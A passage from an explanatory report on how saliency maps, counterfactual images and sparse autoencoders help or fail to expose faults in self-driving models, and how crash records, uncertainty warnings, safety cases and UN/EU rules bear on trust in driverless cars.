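De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the network that received this number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V by Wang and colleagues (not the group that tested head-up displays). A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but it drove 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with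 a lot of variation).

A faithful saliency map could expose the dashboard fault quickly if the engineer chose a frame where the light is on. The map for braking would highlight the dashboard, and she would know that drivers don't decide to brake by looking there. But she would more naturally start with a frame where the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. The light is off in that frame, so a method such as Grad-CAM, which highlights what increases an output, has no glowing light to highlight. She might learn that the pedestrian had no effect, but not why. In the Grand Theft Auto case, a map over the current image could miss the cause entirely, because the car's past positions are not objects in the scene.

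If a saliency map highlighted the dashboard light, engineers would still need a follow-up test, such as editing the light into a picture of an empty road and checking whether the model brakes. De Haan and colleagues' remedy relies on such interventions, not saliency maps. They train one network to work with any subset of the input factors, then find the right subset by letting different versions drive or by asking an expert what to do where the versions disagree. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) continues work on the problem by modelling the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

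### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers test whether maps expose such faults by planting one, so that they know the right answer. In an early test, reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong player would make. One set of agents trained with these hints, and a control set trained with random pixels in the same place. All the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. This is good evidence that a map can reveal a crude shortcut that can't be seen in an agent's behaviour, although the researchers knew where to look.

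In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps reveal a network's reliance on the background, and whether people would act on what the maps showed. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, but that test was easier because the reference was partly built from each method's own map of the empty background.

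In the accompanying study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps (SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image), the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

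### When the engineer doesn't know what to look for

In the 2020 study, the planted background was in every picture, but a real fault may show up only in unusual scenes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They planted a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if every signal moved fewer than 10%.

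They then compared the maps for images containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Each cell of the table shows the similarity for a model that relied on the tag, followed by the similarity for a model that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
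| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Most of the second numbers are nearly as high as the first, so the first are less encouraging than they look. On the dog photos, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the model that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to conclude that the model depended on it, and could have spent days trying to fix a fault that didn't exist.

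The maps can't highlight the tag if none of the images the engineer inspects contains it. Maps from faulty and normal models did differ somewhat on images without the tag, but an engineer rarely has a fault-free copy of her model for comparison, and she couldn't identify the fault from a difference alone. The methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

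Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier. Among those not warned about spurious signals, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. A warning didn't lower the median with SmoothGrad. The only group that rejected the faulty model (median 2) had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names in advance.

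These experiments used image classifiers and attribution methods that were common around 2020, and the participants were not driving engineers. Later studies are consistent with these results but not conclusive. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built on the 2020 design and found that some attribution methods were more promising than others for exposing a planted fault, but again the researchers knew what the fault was. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested two other interpretability methods on artificial images with known biases. Neither was significantly better than a simple baseline that used only the model's outputs, although one, counterfactual images, helped people find the strongest bias.

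### Asking what would change the decision

A counterfactual image is a version of the scene with a small, meaningful change that alters the model's decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of how a scene would have to differ for the car to keep driving instead of stopping. One early method removed objects until the decision changed from "Stop" to "Go". Newer methods use image generators, which can also move objects or change their appearance. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) used an image generator for complex street scenes, but it kept the layout fixed and tended to restyle all objects of the same kind at once.

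*OCTET* (Zemni and colleagues, 2023) represents a scene as 40 blobs, using the same kind of generator as Shi and colleagues' semantic attribution. A search adjusts the position and appearance of the blobs until the model's decision changes, while keeping the picture close to the original. The user can restrict the search to one object, so the method is a good way to follow up a saliency map, which might highlight the car in front without showing whether its distance or its brake lights mattered. In one scene where the model had not chosen to stop, changing only the car in front showed that the model would have stopped if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. Changing other parts of the scene showed that brake lights on a different vehicle would also have made the model stop. Zemni and colleagues had not expected this and suggest investigating it further.

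They also ran a controlled test on driving scenes. They trained a model to decide whether the car could turn right, and planted a fault that made vehicles on the left count against turning. Twenty people studied examples of the model's decisions with counterfactual images, and another 20 studied them without.

| | With counterfactual images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's decision on new images | 70% | 52.5% |
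| Mentioned the planted fault | 65% | 0% |

Nobody had told the participants that there was a fault, and saliency maps did poorly under that condition. The scoring was crude because anyone who used the word "left" in their written answer counted as having found the fault, but nobody in the control group used it. No group saw saliency maps, so the study can't show that counterfactual images are better than maps. Of the people who saw the evidence, 35% still missed the fault.

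Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, automate more of the work. One AI model describes in words how each counterfactual image differs from the original, and another looks for patterns across these descriptions and proposes general rules. An image editor then adds or removes the suspected cause c in many scenes x, and the researchers calculate

causal effect = |average of f(x with c) − f(x without c)|

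where f is 1 for one decision and 0 for the other. An effect of 0 means that, on balance, the edits don't change the decision, and 1 means that they always do.

Applied to Zemni and colleagues' faulty model, this gave 0.51 for dense traffic in general, 0.45 for dense traffic in the left lane and 0.27 for dense traffic close to the car. The planted fault, the left-lane rule, came second, and an engineer still has to recognise that it is the only unreasonable rule of the three. The counterfactual images were essential, because neither people nor language models thought of the left lane when guessing without them. A table in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a 2025 talk by Zablocki, lists "100%" for GIFT next to the 65% and 0% from the user study. The slides mention no participants for the 100%, so it shouldn't be read as a measured gain for users.

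The search for counterfactual images can only make changes that the generator can draw, and it may make several at once. In one of GIFT's examples, a bus appeared in the left lane, but the lighting and the buildings changed too. This is why the separate editing test at the end matters.

### "Driving the Wrong Way"

Motzkus and Bernhard look for faults inside the planners GTRS and iPAD. Just before rating a candidate path, each planner summarises the scene and that path as a vector x. Motzkus and Bernhard train their sparse autoencoder to rebuild this vector from a small number of active components:

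x ≈ Dz

Here z lists how active each component is, and D contains the pattern each one represents. The version chosen for GTRS has 256 components, of which at most 64 can be active at once. It preserves 99.5% of the variation in x, but inserting it lowers the planner's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496.

The method groups components that tend to be active together, which makes them easier to name. It then measures how much each component affects each of the planner's outputs, such as the one for collisions, by setting the component to its average value and recording how much the output changes. For paths likely to end in a collision, components for a car ahead affected the collision outputs much more strongly, as they should.

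Saliency maps helped identify two faults that an engineer could act on. Removing iPAD's rear camera image left every component unchanged, so the planner apparently did not use that camera. In GTRS, the traffic-light output was linked to the presence of a car close ahead. This resembles causal confusion, though here one part of the scene serves as a proxy for another.

For the repair, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off a different component because it lowered several of GTRS's outputs and looked harmful. They also switched off two closely related components. The table compares the planner's scores before and after the repair, with the autoencoder in place both times. Higher scores are better.

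| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying within the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious, avoiding more trouble but making less progress. The gain outweighed the autoencoder's drawbacks, and the planner did not need retraining. However, the benchmark evaluates planned paths in recorded scenes, so no car drove them.

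The paper also doesn't explain what the three components represent. The repair therefore shows that someone can find and remove harmful parts of a planner, but not that understanding them was necessary. As with Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's diversity loss, a better driving score doesn't show that interpretability was the reason. Switching off random sets of three components would show how unusual the improvement is.

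Motzkus and Bernhard consider saliency maps insufficient because they show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent, and because they highlight only the most prominent of the many factors behind a driving decision. The traffic-light fault supports their view, since a map with a bright car on it would look normal. But they didn't test whether engineers find more faults with components than with maps, and they use heatmaps themselves as extra evidence when naming components. The rear-camera fault counts in favour of maps, because there was no measurable gradient to that camera. A plain gradient map of the rear view would therefore have been blank, and an engineer could have noticed this without training an autoencoder.

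### What maps are good for

Saliency maps are best suited to finding gross errors like the unused camera. A gradient map takes one backward pass, while GIFT needs an image generator, an image editor and several language and vision models. An engineer can therefore draw gradient maps for thousands of frames and look for anything odd, such as a camera that never matters or a hot spot on the car's own bonnet. Even if only one suspicion in ten is right, the search may be worthwhile, because she can test each one before changing the model.

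The guidance in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper helps once the engineer suspects a particular signal. The guidance is to choose images that contain the signal and draw the saliency map for the output she thinks it affects. For the dashboard fault, she would choose frames with the light on and draw the map for the braking output.

Atrey and colleagues suggest stating the suspicion so that a test can refute it: something is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They contrast this with a published claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which no obvious experiment could disprove. Shi and colleagues could test their suspicion about the green reflection, and their test with red circles supported it. Atrey and colleagues also warn against edits that change more than intended. For example, moving a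 pedestrian from the pavement into the road also changes her distance from the car, so a change in braking wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues cite a well-known case in which the explanation method LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Such cases show that maps can lead to real faults, but not how often they do. People remember the successes, while nobody counts the hours spent on maps that led nowhere or the faults that the maps missed. Measuring how much maps help requires a comparison group, as in Zemni and colleagues' study, and some models without faults, as in Adebayo and colleagues'. A company could test its own engineers by planting faults in some copies of a driving model and giving saliency maps to half the engineers. It would then count the faults each group finds and the sound copies each group wrongly rejects.

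## What other evidence bears on trust, and what can a saliency map add?

A passenger would still want to know how often the finished car crashes, even if engineers could find every fault they planted in its driving model. Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to provide part of the answer, which people can understand without understanding the model. A crash record also meets the standard for justified trust better than a saliency map does, because the record would very probably have been worse if the cars had been dangerous.

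### How often driverless taxis crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
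| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. All the counts include crashes that somebody else caused. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 169.

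The human baseline covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It isn't adjusted for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But people don't report many crashes to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the bottom row, so the other two rows may understate its advantage. The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

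The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an outside check of Waymo's crash record. The institute's researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

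The mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out how often those companies' driverless cars crash per mile. Waymo's record doesn't show that those cars are safe. It is even less relevant to a Level 2 car, whose safety depends partly on how well its driver watches the road.

### What a record of zero can show

Waymo reports no serious crashes at all in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its page lists each as a 100% reduction. These three results are not equally strong. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

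P(no crash) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when rn = 3, so the bound is 3/n.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

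In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, the upper bound is above the human rate, and average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. Austin is borderline because a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7, puts its upper bound slightly above the human rate.

Deaths are rarer, so comparing death rates takes more miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles (a round number for illustration), a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars did better. Waymo explains in its published FAQ that it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

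The same arithmetic applies to a private owner's experience. Someone whose car has driven itself for 3,000 miles without a dangerous mistake can conclude only that such mistakes happen less than about once per 1,000 miles, though most people would probably feel much surer of the car than that.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. Waymo's analyses mostly pool software versions, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but an update could introduce a fault that wouldn't show up in the earlier miles.

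### An average record and a single decision

A passenger choosing a taxi can reasonably rely on the average crash rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of an injury crash.

A supervising driver has to judge the next few seconds, when the risk can be far from the average error rate. Suppose a car meets a million junctions, 1,000 of which have temporary signals facing a low sun. It makes 50 errors at those 1,000 and 50 at all the others. Its overall error rate is 0.01%, but its rate at the junctions with temporary signals is 5%. A crash record also leaves out dangerous decisions that happen not to cause a crash, such as the Waymo car driving past the school bus in Austin.

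A saliency map does at least belong to a single decision. But a map that looks much the same for good and bad decisions gives the driver little to go on, and a warning that the system is unsure addresses the problem more directly. Suppose a warning sounds at 80 of the car's 100 errors, and also at 1% of the junctions it handles correctly, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Then

P(error | warning) = 80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

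This is 80 times the average risk, so the warning is informative. But more than 99% of the warnings would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. If the system cut its false alarms to 100, the probability that a warning is correct would rise to 44%, and drivers would have good reason to react to every one.

Researchers have to validate such a warning against outcomes. About 90% of the decisions to which the system assigns 90% confidence should be right, and this should also hold in fog, at roadworks and in other conditions that are rare in the training data. The system gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong, so the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a decision is safe.

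The warning is also only useful if someone can act on it. A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't, so the car should slow down or ask for help instead. Asking for help only works if the answer is correct, and in Austin the car was given a wrong answer.

Too many messages can be a nuisance even when they are accurate. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people simulated rides with two messaging policies. In one, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it delayed some messages by 20 seconds and omitted others, depending on how much the event mattered and whether the passenger was busy with a phone. Passengers found the selective policy much less disruptive, and their trust didn't differ detectably between the two. Because the messages described events rather than uncertainty, the experiment provides evidence about when to give a warning but not about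 whether warnings calibrate trust.

### Safety cases and current rules

To show that a new version is safe enough to release, Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. It doesn't treat its crash record as proof of this. One claim in a safety case might be that the car yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings throughout its service area. The argument would explain which situations the tests have to cover and why they cover them, and the evidence would include results from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

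The United Nations has built its new rules for automated driving around this idea. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes a draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026. The draft requires a safety case, recorded driving data and reports on vehicles in service. Its standard is a "competent and careful human driver", which is more demanding than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited systems for managing safety over the vehicle's life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

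The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. Meanwhile, officials have been drafting GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which is meant to help manufacturers and authorities agree on what counts as evidence.

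The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). Approval authorities assess the driving system against technical specifications, and the Commission added automated valet parking in a 2026 amendment. In the United Kingdom, much of the detail under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is still to come, according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) has asked for public comments on the UN's companion technical regulation before settling the government's position. In a separate notice, NHTSA (2026) seeks to keep a streamlined version of its crash-reporting requirement for three more years.

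None of these regimes appears to require an explanation of individual driving decisions, or to give credit for a high interpretability score. They mostly concern how the manufacturer manages risk, how it tested the vehicle and what has happened on the road. A manufacturer could include saliency maps in a safety case, since the UN drafts allow different kinds of evidence. The assessor would then have to ask what claim the maps support and what evidence shows that they are accurate.

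### When the model writes its reasons

Models such as Alpamayo-R1 write out their reasoning, and a sentence can show whether the model read a speed sign as 30 or 80, which a saliency map can't. A driver can also understand "slowing for the cyclist" more easily than a heatmap and disagree with it more precisely.

*UniDrive* produces sentences of this kind but doesn't drive, so they don't explain a decision of its own. From a short video, it names the main hazard, draws a box around it and recommends what the driver should do. Twenty-five drivers aged 20 to 32, recruited on campus, compared it with Video-LLaMA, a general video model, on 30 difficult scenes. They preferred UniDrive's explanations for trustworthiness 82% of the time and chose its descriptions as more accurate 76.8% of the time. In at least 39 of the 750 comparisons, then, a driver trusted UniDrive more without judging it more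 accurate.

The drivers' preference for UniDrive agreed with correctness on average. Its boxes overlapped the labelled hazard much better than Video-LLaMA's, with an intersection over union of 61% against 43%. But this doesn't show that the drivers could tell when UniDrive was wrong. In one of the paper's failure cases, a pedestrian is walking in the car's lane and the correct advice is to brake and yield. UniDrive instead described a dark vehicle parked on the right and advised moving slightly and passing it. That advice sounds sensible to a driver who hasn't noticed the pedestrian, and this is the driver who most needs the explanation.

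Good wording is also weak evidence that a system has found the hazard. Removing the part of UniDrive that processes high-resolution images reduced its overlap with small hazards by 60%, but reduced four scores that compare its sentences with human-written ones by only 5% to 14%.

When a model both drives and explains its driving, researchers can check whether its written explanations match its actions. The simplest check is for contradictions, such as a model that writes "stopping for the red light" and accelerates. Passing this check proves little, because a model could plan its path from one set of cues and write a conventional explanation from another.

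Changing the scene is a stronger test. Suppose a model slows in 100 scenes and each time outputs the explanation that it is slowing for a pedestrian. A tester removes the pedestrian and nothing else. If the model then keeps its speed in 60 scenes but slows as before in 40, the pedestrian made the difference in only 60. Some of the 40 may have had another good reason to slow, such as a red light, so the tester would have to remove that too before calling the explanation wrong.

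The tester can also edit the written reason and leave the scene unchanged. If the path doesn't change when "pedestrian ahead" becomes "road clear", the model isn't using the written reason to plan. The original reason could still be correct about what influenced the path, so this test can't replace the first test. Asking drivers which written reason they prefer can't replace either test.

### Where a saliency map could contribute

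Saliency maps are useful for checking the reasons a model writes for its decisions. If a model writes that it is braking for a cyclist, an engineer can use whole-object occlusion to measure how much the cyclist affected the braking. A large mismatch between the stated reason and the measured effect would mean that the sentence, the map or both are wrong.

In an incident investigation, a saliency map could suggest what to change when investigators replay the event. They would need the original sensor recording and the exact software version, and would first have to confirm that the replay reproduces what the car did. They should base any finding about the cause on the edited replay and record the map as the reason for trying that edit. Some incidents don't need a map. In Austin, the exchange between the car and the assistant already shows an important part of what went wrong.

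Before a release, engineers could draw saliency maps for the old and new software on the same recorded drives, then test the scenes where the maps differ most in a simulator. They should also plant faults to see whether the maps expose them, and compare the selected scenes with an equal number picked at random. If the random scenes reveal just as many failures, the maps add work without helping to find failures.

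Within a safety case, a map can help with a narrow claim, such as that roadside advertisements don't make the car brake. Engineers could use maps to find the advertisements that seem most likely to affect the model, then test otherwise identical scenes with and without them. The evidence for the claim would be how the car brakes in those scenes, and the 3/n rule applies here too. If the car never brakes wrongly in 300 independent, representative test scenes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or one false braking a day for a car that passes 100 advertisements daily. The engineers would need a separate set of scenes to calculate that bound, because the scenes they picked with the maps are not a representative sample.
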